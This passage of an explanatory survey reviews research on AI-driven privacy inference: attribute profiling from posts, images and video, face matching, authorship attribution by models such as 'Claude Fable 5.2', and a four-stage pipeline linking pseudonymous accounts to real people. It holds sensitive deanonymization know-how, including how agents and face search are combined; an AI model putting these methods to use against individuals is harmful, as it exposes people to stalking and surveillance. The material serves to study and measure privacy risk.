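Labelling the pictures took about 40 hours of human work, worth $1,400, while GPT-4V did it in five minutes for $12. The wording of the request affected the results far more than the choice of model. When asked plainly, GPT-4V refused 54.5% of the time and got only 20.6% right, but it never refused with the wording used in the main test. A test that counted refusals as inability would have found only about a quarter of what the model could do.

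### Agents that read long histories

Both of those tests used short profiles or single pictures. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoProfiler, a system that works through much longer histories. It divides the work among four agents, which plan the next step, collect posts, extract personal details and resolve contradictions. They process ten posts at a time and update the profile as they go.

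AutoProfiler inferred an average of 86 attributes for each of 250 very active Reddit users, who had an average of 857 posts and comments each. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes and accepted nearly all of them, but they too had no independent record of the users' real attributes. The Twitter test allowed a better check because it used celebrities, academics and doctoral students whose details are public. There, 82% to 91% of the inferred attributes were correct, depending on the model and the group. For the celebrities, however, another copy of GPT-4 judged the answers using its own information about them.

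Du and colleagues also report accuracies of 85% to 92% for five models and 95% for GPT-5. These figures are the share of celebrity accounts whose owner GPT-4 could name from the inferred profile and the fact that the person was famous, not the accuracy of the inferred attributes.

To find out how much AutoProfiler's four agents add, the researchers compared the system with the simpler method of Staab and colleagues, which gives a model the text and asks for the attributes directly. They used SynthPAI, a set of comments by 300 invented users.

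| Attribute | GPT-4, simpler method | GPT-5, simpler method | GPT-4, AutoProfiler | GPT-5, AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 93% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Home location | 80% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| Occupation | 74% | 78% | 95% | 98% |
| Education | 73% | 75% | 81% | 84% |
| Age | 69% | 72% | 81% | 85% |
| Income | 67% | 68% | 76% | 79% |

On every attribute here, changing the method used with GPT-4 improved results more than replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 did. The extra steps add little cost or time. In the Twitter test, the full system cost $0.59 and took 30 seconds per person, while the extracting agent alone cost $0.23 and took 7 seconds. A human took about an hour.

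### Text with the names removed

Organizations often remove names, places and numbers from text before sharing it. The invented teacher's post shows the weakness of this approach, since it names neither a person nor a place. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial Microsoft tool that masks such details, and GPT-4 still inferred home location with 55% accuracy, down from 86%.

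The tool worked best on details people had stated outright. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the labels the researchers had rated easiest, and from 78% to 64% on those of medium difficulty. On the hardest labels it fell from 69% to 62%, but there were only 13 of these, so the difference is one answer. The Twitter results for AutoProfiler also come from tweets that Du and colleagues had masked in this way.

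Newer anonymization tools still fall short. *RAT-Bench* (2026) scores them by whether a model can infer enough from the cleaned text to single out a person in the US population. Even the best tools were far from perfect. Those built on language models balanced privacy and the usefulness of the text better, but cost more to run.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) is the largest test on real conversations. It used data from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who donated their complete ChatGPT histories and stated their age, sex and country. The Reddit studies lack such self-reported answers. The researchers removed messages in which users described themselves, then had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B infer the three attributes from the rest. The model identified the right country for 81% of users. That figure may be too high,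 because the filter looked for statements about age, sex, family role, religion and ethnicity, and may have left place names in the text.

### Video and sound

Video adds movement, sequence and sometimes speech. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China and concluded that models are "superhuman" at inferring seven attributes from the videos. In their most striking result, GPT-4o mini was right about occupation in 77% of the cases it answered, compared with 30% for human judges. But it answered only 3.5% of cases, while the humans always answered and would also have scored higher if they could have skipped all but the easiest videos.

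The comparison looks different if an unanswered question counts as a failure. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, which watched the full videos:

| Attribute | Model, when it answered | Model, unanswered counted as wrong | Human judges, same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 79% | 59% | 67% |
| Age | 50% | 40% | 56% |
| Marital status | 67% | 24% | 48% |
| Education | 36% | 25% | 38% |
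| Occupation | 35% | 27% | 30% |
| Home location | 37% | 28% | 21% |
| Income | 18% | 14% | 23% |

By this measure, the model beat the human judges only on location. The comparison is rough because the judges were mostly students and graduates in their twenties and saw only about a fifth of the videos. A model that answers rarely but accurately could still be useful to someone profiling many people.

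The same study offers some evidence that models use more than a single frame of a video. Qwen2.5-VL-72B inferred age correctly 54% of the time with the full video and 47% with a single image. The explanations were less reliable, as models often cited mobile phones as evidence even though the presence of phones tended to make their answers worse.

Inferring attributes from sound is less developed. *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, 2025) found that multimodal models had limited ability to infer attributes directly from audio, but that a system combining audio models with language models did much better.

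### Base rates and stereotypes

The main objection to these results is that a model can guess correctly without having learned anything about the person. If 90% of the users in a test are men, always answering "male" scores 90%, but giving everyone the same answer doesn't help tell one person from another. The 98% accuracy for sex on Reddit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the labelled users were men.

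Zaman and Garimella publish enough detail to make the comparison. The last row below comes from a test by Staab and colleagues, in which GPT-4 guessed the sex of 1,900 Twitter users drawn from a dataset with equal numbers of men and women.

| Attribute and data | Always the most common answer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Country, ChatGPT histories | 43% | 81% |
| Sex, ChatGPT histories | 66% | 76% |
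| Age bracket, ChatGPT histories | 40% | 52% |
| Sex, tweets | 50% | 90% |

Inferences of country and sex are more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, although the advantage for sex is much smaller in the ChatGPT histories than in the tweets. Inferences of home city, place of birth and occupation probably also beat this baseline, because these attributes have so many possible values that always guessing the same one would rarely be right.

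Age can be inferred only partly. Zaman and Garimella also trained a conventional classifier, which did nearly as well as the language model. On age, the classifier had a weighted F1 of 0.48 and the language model 0.51. Weighted F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, averaged over the possible answers.

The evidence is weaker for other attributes. GPT-4V inferred relationship status from pictures with 69% accuracy, but that was 18 of 26 answers on a question with two options, where random guessing would average 13. For 212 Indian users, the model inferred religion from ChatGPT histories with a weighted F1 of 0.71. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, and if the sample was similar, answering "Hindu" every time would also score 0.71. The model's score rose to 0.83 with YouTube searches, so they may contain information about religion. Income and voting preference were the hardest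 to infer from any of the users' data, with best scores of 0.62 and 0.52.

A model can also vary its answers and still rely on stereotypes. Zaman and Garimella found four recurring assumptions in 600 of the model's explanations: that people who discuss technical topics are men, that people with technical skill are Westerners, that people with fluent English are Americans, and that people with modern interests are young. The model's errors fit these assumptions. It misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men and did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. When it placed someone outside the four countries, it chose the United States or Britain 113 times out of 124.

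But some of these associations are real, and a model that uses them will guess correctly more often on average. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few facts about people from US census records, such as occupation and area, and asked it to guess another. On all five attributes tested, GPT-4 did better than always guessing the most common answer. On three of them, including income, it nearly matched classifiers trained on about 100,000 records. This kind of inference works best on typical people and fails for less typical people, such as a woman who asks about Linux or a 60-year-old who designs 3D models.

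*DAIQ* (2025) proposes isolating the stereotypes by prompting models to guess the demographics of a question's author when the question contains no demographic clues. The right response is to decline, and any guess must come from an association with the question's topic or wording.

### Larger and newer models

In the clearest comparison by size, from Staab and colleagues, Meta's Llama 2 matched 51% of the Reddit labels with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) also found that larger models were generally more accurate within the Llama 2 and Qwen3 families, but size predicted accuracy poorly across families. Llama 2 13B did much worse than several smaller models, and Google's Gemma 4 12B beat Qwen3 14B.

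Tömekçe and colleagues found that their seven models ranked in nearly the same order at inferring personal attributes from images as on MMMU, a general test of image understanding and reasoning. They conclude that better general models will also be better at profiling people. Seven models from different developers are weak evidence for a trend, and Google's Gemini Pro scored poorly partly because it often responded that sex could not be inferred from a picture without a person. But the trend is plausible, since reading a sign or recognising a uniform helps with both tasks.

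Detecting private information in images seems to depend much less on model size. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models recognise, read and locate details such as names, faces and medical records. Qwen3-VL scored 0.35, 0.38 and 0.38 out of 1 with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and InternVL3.5 scored 0.36, 0.36 and 0.37 with 8, 14 and 38 billion. The benchmark counted refusals as failures, which may hide some improvement with size. The task also requires little of the indirect reasoning that the Reddit tests measure.

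Scores on several of the usual tests can no longer rise much. Accuracy at inferring sex is 98% on the Reddit comments and 95% on the pictures, and on SynthPAI it rose by less than half a percentage point from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the simpler method. The overall Reddit score also has little room to rise, because GPT-4 was within five percentage points of the rate at which the labellers agreed. On the labels that both labellers gave, GPT-4 already scored 92.7%.

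Scores on age, education and income have more room to improve, but a low score may mean that the text does not contain the answer. GPT-4's accuracy on income rose from 63% to 87% when its second guess also counted, so many of its errors were near misses, such as guessing "low income" for someone with no income. Tests that use answers from the users themselves, like the one by Zaman and Garimella, have the most room to show growth, because a model can get credit for an inference that no human labeller would have made.

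## Recognising a person by face or writing style

A face or a distinctive writing style can identify a person on its own, while age, job and home city narrow the search. In published tests of face matching, specialised systems do far better than general multimodal models. The newest general models can name some authors from a single text, without being given other writing samples to compare it with.

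### Turning a face into numbers

A face recognition system uses a neural network to turn a photograph of a face into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. FaceNet, which Google researchers published in 2015, used 128 numbers per face. Its training compared three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and adjusted the network until the two vectors for the same person were closer together than those for different people. A network trained this way also works on people who were not in its training data, so an operator can add a new person with one photograph and no further training.

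The system's candidate pool, called a gallery, contains a vector for each stored face, usually linked to a name or a web page. The system calculates the new face's vector and finds the closest ones in the gallery. If none is closer than a chosen threshold, it returns no match. A stricter threshold returns fewer strangers but misses more people whose photographs are old or dark.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests, measures both kinds of error. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return someone. NIST (2019) also distinguishes automatic identification, which uses a threshold, from investigation, in which the system lists the closest faces, however poor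 the match, and a person checks them.

The best systems now make few errors on good photographs. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a threshold where one in 1,000 searches for someone not in the database returned a false match. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, says it came first in NIST's largest test, which has a database of 12 million identities. It also reports over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in a test that uses visa and border photographs, though that percentage doesn't show how many people the system still misses.

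### Why the size of the gallery matters

NIST also tests whether a system can tell if two photographs show the same person. Vendors such as ROC (2025) quote their results at a false-match rate of one in a million, meaning that the system wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers. A search compares the new face with every face in the gallery, so the chance of a false match grows with the size of the gallery. If the false-match rate per comparison is *f* and the gallery contains *N* strangers, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. The table shows this chance for a rate of one in a million.

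| Strangers in the gallery | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 12 million | 12 | over 99.99% |

The formula assumes that every comparison carries the same independent risk of a false match, but someone with an identical twin in the gallery has a much higher risk than the table shows.

To keep the chance of a false match to one in 1,000 when searching a gallery of a million, the operator needs a threshold that wrongly accepts only one pair in a billion. NEC's result shows that a good algorithm can find nearly everyone at a very strict threshold in the kind of photographs NIST uses. A blurred face in the background of a party picture is much more likely to score below such a threshold.

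Operators still want large galleries because they cannot find a person who is not in the gallery. Clearview AI, an American company that sells face search to police, has over 70 billion images from the public web, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI Biometrics News*. At a false-match rate of one in a million, each search would return about 70,000 false matches. Searching a gallery of that size therefore requires a far stricter threshold, or people to sort through the closest faces. Michigan Public (2023) showed example results from PimEyes, a face search engine open to the public, and some were pictures of other people.

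### Face search with a web-searching agent

Clearview has built a prototype, InquiryIQ, that passes a possible match from a face search to an AI agent, which then searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates. Lacsina describes it in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, which summarises an investigation that WIRED published in September 2026.

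Clearview's login page sent interface code to visitors' browsers before they signed in, and this code gives evidence of how the agent works. According to the Russian-language account *Оруэлл о таком даже не подозревал* (Antipov, 2026), the agent opens the pages it finds, runs face recognition on their pictures and builds a graph of possible identities and the links between them. An investigator can add details such as age, sex and hair colour to guide the search. The prototype included a choice of language models from xAI and Amazon's Bedrock service, which Clearview says was for its developers to compare. The code doesn't include the part that runs on Clearview's servers, so it doesn't show how accurate the system is.

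Clearview says that no police force has used InquiryIQ and that people would have to verify what it finds. The interface displays a warning that the accounts, demographic details and arrest records the tool gathers may be wrong.

In principle, a web search can resolve the ambiguity that a large gallery creates. If a face search returns the right person and 12 strangers, choosing between them takes only 3.7 bits of information, and knowing the person's home city would usually be enough. Age and sex would help less, because strangers whose faces match by mistake are often the same age and sex as the person. But if the web search starts from a false match, the agent will find the wrong person's real employer and address. These details may make the profile look more convincing, although they don't support the original match.

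### Face matching by general models

A general multimodal model can name a face from memory only if its training data included pictures of that person together with the name, for example in captions, because it has no gallery of its own to search. It may therefore recognise a film star, but not someone with no captioned photographs in that data.

A model can compare two photographs without knowing who is in them, and this ability is easier to test. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested whether open models could tell if two photographs showed the same person, using 6,000 pairs from each of several collections. Half of the pairs showed the same person, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the share of correct answers for three families of models and for a specialised system.

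| Model and parameters | Everyday web photographs (LFW) | Photographs 30 years apart (AgeDB) | Average of six collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 1 billion | 69% | 56% | 62% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 88% | 52% | 72% |
| InternVL3, 38 billion | 90% | 56% | 73% |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion | 63% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 93% | 66% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 78% | 54% | 67% |
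| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 89% | 59% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 79% | 59% | 70% |
| Specialised system | 99.8% | 98% | 97% |

Moving from the smallest model in a family to the next size up raised the average by 10 to 23 percentage points. After that, InternVL3 barely improved from 8 to 38 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL got worse from 7 to 32 billion. Size also made little difference on photographs taken 30 years apart, where most of these models scored close to chance.

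The specialised system has only tens of millions of parameters, so what a model is trained to do matters far more here than its size. A second specialised system averaged 93%, still better than any general model. It was trained on computer-generated faces, so its lead is unlikely to come from having seen the people in the test. Further training on faces helped a general model only slightly. FaceLLM, a version of the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 trained this way, averaged 74%, compared with 72% for the original.

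The general models' accuracy also varied more across ethnic groups than the specialised system's. On another collection of photos, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL correctly judged 77% of pairs showing white people and 60% of pairs showing African people. The specialised system scored 99% and 98%.

These error rates rule out using the models to search a large gallery. Even if a model wrongly accepted only 1% of strangers, searching a gallery of a million pictures would produce 10,000 false matches. The model would also have to process a million pairs of pictures, whereas a specialised system calculates one vector for each picture and then only compares the vectors. An agent with access to a face search engine can avoid both problems by leaving the matching to the engine.

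The strongest commercial models may do better, but Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel did not test them because of restrictions in the datasets' licences. An earlier test, *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025), put 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces to 26 open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found much room for improvement in all of them. Those models are now several generations old, and many of the questions were about skills other than recognising people, such as reading expressions.

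### When a model declines to answer

Developers train models not to name private people, so a test of a released product may measure the developer's policy instead of the model's ability. Suppose a model can recognise 50 of 100 faces but declines to answer for 90 of the 100, chosen at random. It will score about 5%. If the next version recognises the same 50 faces but declines only 20 of the 100, it will score about 40%.

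Refusal rates can vary widely between products that use the same model. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to name the users who wrote 1,258 Reddit comments. The model gave no answer for 323 of them (26%) in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, but for only 14 through Anthropic's API for developers. Through the API, it named the right user for 31% of the comments it answered. If it had been equally accurate on the comments it answered in Claude Code, its score there would have been 23% with refusals counted as failures.

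A low score for naming people is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report refusals separately. Asking a model whether two photographs show the same person partly avoids this problem, because the model doesn't have to name anyone, but this test cannot show which faces the model has memorised.

### Identifying authors by their style

Working out who wrote a text is called authorship attribution. The classical method, stylometry, measures habits that writers seldom control deliberately, such as how often they use "upon". In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used word counts to attribute 12 disputed *Federalist* papers to James Madison. The *Federalist* papers are essays of 900 to 3,500 words, written in the 1780s in support of the US Constitution. Mosteller and Wallace had only two candidates to choose between, Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

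Later researchers worked with far more candidates. In 2012 Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the Netflix study, and colleagues matched sets of three blog posts against 100,000 blogs and named the right one about 20% of the time. In 2023 Leonard Bauersfeld and colleagues used the text and references of research papers to attribute up to 73% of them to the right author, out of up to 2,000 candidates. These methods need samples of every candidate's writing.

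A general language model can compare two texts without special training, but it may do so badly. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, found that GPT-4.1 tended to rate two news articles as very different in style even when they were equally formal. They therefore built an agent that first measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary, then gives GPT-4.1 the measurements to guide its judgement.

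In the first test, the agent had to recognise articles by one or more target authors, who wrote half of the test set. Each test text was a single news article of unstated length. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Target authors | Sample articles per author | GPT-4.1 alone | Agent with style measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
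| 3 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 500 | not reported | 0.36 |

With three targets, GPT-4.1 alone was not much better than a simple comparison of the texts' vectors, which scored 0.17 with three targets and 0.50 with one. The measurements helped the agent most when it had many samples, although the benefit levelled off at about 300 per author, and few people other than journalists have published that many signed articles.

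The agent did much worse when it had to find the candidates itself. Using web search and the model's own knowledge, it included the true author in a list of 20 names for only 1.2% of 1,000 articles, and the full process never identified the true author. With a prepared database of authors and their articles, it listed the true author for 78% of articles, but its first choice was right only 7.8% of the time. When the true author was on the list, it chose correctly in 12.5% of cases, compared with 5% for a random pick.

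### Naming an author from a single text

When someone pastes their own unsigned writing into a chatbot and it names them, it may not have recognised their style, because some products give the model information about the account holder. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Claude Code quote the user's email address while attributing a text the user had written.

Their main experiment excluded such details. The models had no web access, candidate list or writing samples, and received one text at a time. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers used texts that had never been published with their authors' names or that had only recently appeared online. The largest set was 15,136 peer reviews written by 3,342 people for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Only Hal Daumé III, a co-author who had helped run the conference, had access to them.

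| Text given to Claude Fable 5.2 | Number of texts | Candidate names supplied | Right author named |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ICML review | 15,136 | none | 55% |
| One ICML review | 2,000 | 3,672 | 76% |
| One Reddit comment | 1,258 | none | 31% |
| One story of under 500 words | 29 | none | 14% |
| One story of over 4,000 words | 30 | none | 43% |

The candidate list left out reviewers who had opted out, so the highest possible score with the list was 84%. The model therefore identified about nine in ten of the reviewers it could have identified. It did far better than the GPT-4.1 agent, but the two tests used different kinds of text, and machine-learning researchers probably have more writing online than most people.

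Other models named fewer of the reviews' authors. Claude Opus 5.5 named 49%, Gemini 4 Argon 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. On Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 scored 31% and Opus 5.5 scored 17%, though Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 less than two months before Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 used a higher reasoning setting, but raising Opus 5.5 to the same setting barely changed its accuracy in a smaller Reddit test. The comparison cannot separate the effects of model size, training data and training method.

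Identification depended most on how much information the model already had about the author. Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate how familiar the name was. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated most familiar and for none by people it rated unknown. On Reddit, it identified the username for 69% of comments by users with over 500 posts in the same forum in the past year, but for only 2% of comments by users with none. Many people have published too little for this method to work on them. A Reddit username also reveals a real identity only if something else connects the account to a person.

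Longer reasoning helped Fable 5.2 identify authors who were slightly familiar to it. On comments from 19 Reddit accounts that it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest. On very familiar accounts, accuracy stayed at 88% to 89%.

Fable 5.2's stated confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. On the recently published texts, it was right 27% of the time overall, but 87% of the time on the quarter of its answers where it reported at least 25% confidence. Someone who acted only on those answers would still correctly identify who wrote about 22% of the texts, and would make far fewer false accusations.

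It is less clear how much of this ability depends on style. Fable 5.2 named the author of 80% of the 106 published peer reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, compared with 17% of the other 1,453. The researchers also gave Opus 5.5 only the topic keywords of 34 recent research papers and asked it to name two people who worked on the problem. For 12% of the papers, at least one of the two was an author. This share rose to 53% when the model had the title and abstract. When it had the full text and was asked to name an author, it was right for 76%. The model can therefore get much of this result from knowing who works on a narrow problem, without seeing the body of the paper.

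Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of each text while keeping its meaning. On 398 peer reviews contributed by six volunteers, this reduced the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon in identifying authors from about 41% to 15%. On research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%, because a paper's subject, methods and findings remain after its sentences change.

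## Linking an anonymous account to a person

An agent with web search can find people whom a model could not identify from memory, by searching for someone who matches the facts in their posts. Lermen and colleagues tested such an agent on the open web, then built a pipeline with a fixed candidate pool to measure what each step contributes.

### An agent on the open web

The main test used 338 people whose accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised what each person had posted and removed anything that would lead straight to them, such as personal websites, usernames and code repositories. It kept employers, universities, interests, local businesses and the names of colleagues. The agent then had to identify each person from the edited summary.

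It named the right person in 226 cases (67%), named the wrong one in 25 and abstained in 86, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. It did less well on two small groups of Reddit users:

| People sought | Number | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 (67%) | 25 | 90% |
| Reddit users in academic forums | 25 | 13 (52%) | 5 | 72% |
| Reddit users in a software careers forum | 36 | 9 (25%) | 1 | 90% |

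Lermen and colleagues suggest that members of the careers group were harder to identify because many of them discussed software work in general terms, without mentioning an employer or a project that the agent could search for.

This kind of test gives only one combination of precision and recall, so it cannot show how many people the agent would find if it had to be more certain. It also cannot separate the agent's contribution from the search engine's.

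### The four stages

The pipeline avoids both problems by searching a fixed pool in four stages.

1. **Extract.** A language model turns a person's posts into a short profile.
2. **Search.** An embedding model turns each profile into a vector, much as a face recognition system does with a photograph. Profiles with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the system can quickly list the closest candidates.
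3. **Reason.** A language model picks the best match from the shortlist or abstains. In some tests a stronger model then checks the chosen pair.
4. **Calibrate.** The system gives each proposed match a confidence score and reports only those above a threshold.

In the largest test, Lermen and colleagues started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. That makes about 88 million possible pairs, far too many for a language model to read. Comparing vectors takes little computation, so that step came first, and the language model had to consider only the 100 closest candidates for each person.

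This test reverses the agent's task. It represents someone, such as a stalker or an employer, who knows a person's name and wants to find their pseudonymous account.

### What each stage adds

For comparison, the researchers adapted the method Narayanan and Shmatikov used on Netflix ratings. The adapted version described each person by 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages, cities and companies. The table shows recall at three levels of precision.

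| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The classical method's 0.1% is one person out of 987. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its scores could not separate those cases from its many mistakes. It was also at a disadvantage because its list of 332 attributes leaves out most of what people write. Embedding search finds many of the right accounts, but it also has trouble separating them from its mistakes, though less than the classical method does. Its confidence score is based on how far the best candidate stands out from the second best, which is unreliable when almost no errors are allowed.

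The two bottom rows differ only in how long GPT-5.2 reasoned when checking a match that a cheaper model, Grok 4.1 Fast, had chosen. Longer reasoning could help GPT-5.2 tell right matches from wrong ones but could not find an account that Grok had missed, which may be why it made no difference at 90% precision.

The advantage at 99% precision is less certain than it looks. A recall of 45.1% means about 445 correct matches, and 99% precision allows only four wrong ones, so a couple of confident mistakes can change the recall substantially. Lermen and colleagues also report a recall of 33.0% in their test of different pool sizes, for what appears to be the same method, pool and precision. They do not explain why this differs from 45.1%, and it is below the low-effort result in the table.

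### Reddit users and how much they post

People seldom link their accounts openly, so the researchers also split individual Reddit accounts in two and tested whether the pipeline could match the halves. One test separated what 9,781 people wrote in Reddit's largest film forum from what they wrote in five smaller ones. The pipeline received only their views on films, with estimated ratings and dates, and nothing about jobs or cities.

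This was much harder. At 99% precision, the classical method identified no one and the pipeline identified 2.8% of users. But this test gives better evidence that longer reasoning helps. High reasoning effort raised recall at 90% precision from 5.2% to 8.5% (roughly 510 to 830 people). At that precision, the comparison involves dozens of wrong matches instead of three or four, so the improvement is less likely to be due to luck.

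Recall depended heavily on how many films a person had discussed in both halves:

| Films in common | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

The test left out people with no films in common, so recall across all users of these forums would be lower. Those with ten or more films in common probably wrote more about each one, which would give the model more to compare. In CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*, Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of EFF warns that even a small amount of identifying information might let somebody make the link. The pipeline made the link in about one in 32 cases for people with a single film in common.

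In the other Reddit test, the researchers split each account's history into an earlier and a later half by discarding a year of comments from the middle. They then looked for the later halves of 5,000 accounts among 10,000 candidates. This resembles finding someone who has abandoned one account and opened another. This time, the pipeline could use everything people had written outside the discarded year.

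| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method, using the forums each person posted in | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Embedding search alone | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With a model choosing from the top 15 | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With proposed matches also ranked against each other | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The method in the last row ranks the proposed matches with a tournament. In each of 15 rounds, a small model, GPT-5-mini, compared pairs of matches and picked the more plausible one in each pair. Matches that kept winning rose in the ranking. The tournament didn't change any of the names the system proposed, so the whole gain of about 20 percentage points came from ranking them more accurately.

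On the film data, the tournament performed worse than GPT-5.2's own confidence scores, with a recall of 3.6% rather than 8.7% at 90% precision. Lermen and colleagues point out that GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort is much more powerful than GPT-5-mini, which judged the tournament.

### From 89,000 candidates to a million

A platform such as Reddit has far more users than any of these tests included. To estimate performance at that scale, the researchers reran the LinkedIn test with pools of different sizes and drew a line through the results. The figures are recall at 90% precision, and the last three rows are extrapolations.

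| Candidate pool | Search and reasoning | Search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| 89,000 | 55% | 27% |
| 1 million (estimated) | 45% | 12% |
| 10 million (estimated) | 36% | 0% |
| 100 million (estimated) | 27% | 0% |

For a pool of *N* candidates, the fitted line for search and reasoning is recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(*N*). Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers recall by about nine percentage points, compared with about 14 for search alone.

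The estimate for a million candidates is a fairly modest extrapolation, since that pool is only 11 times the size of the one tested. The estimate for 100 million extends the line by a factor of more than 1,000, and the line may not stay straight. In the example from Rocher and colleagues, a straight line through the success rates for 100 and 1,000 candidates would have predicted 61% at 10,000, but the actual rate was about 21%. The decline in the LinkedIn results has not steepened in this way so far. Recall fell by 14 points between 100 and 1,000 candidates, by five between 1,000 and 10,000, and by eight between 10,000 and 89,000.

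How hard it is to find someone also depends on who else is in the pool. Everyone in this pool used Hacker News, where many people have similar jobs and interests. Adding a million nurses and farmers would make a programmer harder to find only if their profiles looked like a programmer's.

For the Reddit accounts split by time, the same kind of line gives a recall of about 35% among a million candidates, down from 67% among 10,000. The line is based on only three pool sizes, and Lermen and colleagues call the result a coarse extrapolation with large margins of error.

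These lines show how one set of models performs as the number of candidates grows. They do not show how a larger or newer model would perform, because the researchers varied only the reasoning effort and did not compare model sizes or generations. With reasoning, the line was higher and flatter than with search alone, so a better model might also raise and flatten it. In a post about the work, Lermen and colleagues say they expect future models to perform better at lower cost, but these experiments did not test that.

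### When most people have no match

In all the tests so far, the pool of candidates included the person being sought. But someone who tried to match every account on a forum to a LinkedIn profile would find that many of the owners don't have one.

Lermen and colleagues capture this with π, the share of searches for which a true match exists. Three rates describe the system at a given threshold:

- *T*, the true-match rate, is the same as recall.
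- *M*, the false-match rate, is the share of people with a match for whom it names somebody else.
- *F*, the false identification rate, is the share of people without a match for whom it names anyone.

Together with π, these rates determine precision:

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

Take an invented system with *T* = 0.45, *M* = 0.05 and *F* = 0.01, and run it on 100,000 accounts:

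| π | Accounts with a match | Correct names | Wrong names, match exists | Wrong names, no match exists | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 900 | 76% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 990 | 30% |

The system is the same in every row. It wrongly names only 1% of the people who have no match, but the last row includes so many of these people that most of its identifications are false.

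An operator can respond by raising the threshold, which lowers all three rates. Lermen and colleagues tried this on the Reddit accounts split by time, using 5,000 accounts with a match and 5,000 without. They report that search and reasoning kept recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even when only one account in 10,000 has a match (π = 0.0001).

The evidence for that result is weaker than for the others. With π = 0.0001 and *T* = 0.09, the formula gives 90% precision only if *F* is at most about one in a million. A single wrong name among 5,000 accounts would be a rate of 200 in a million, so the result must come from a threshold at which the system named nobody for any of them. Zero errors in 5,000 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 600 in a million, at which precision would be only about 1.5%. Testing the claim properly would take millions of accounts without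 a match.

### Careful users and memorised answers

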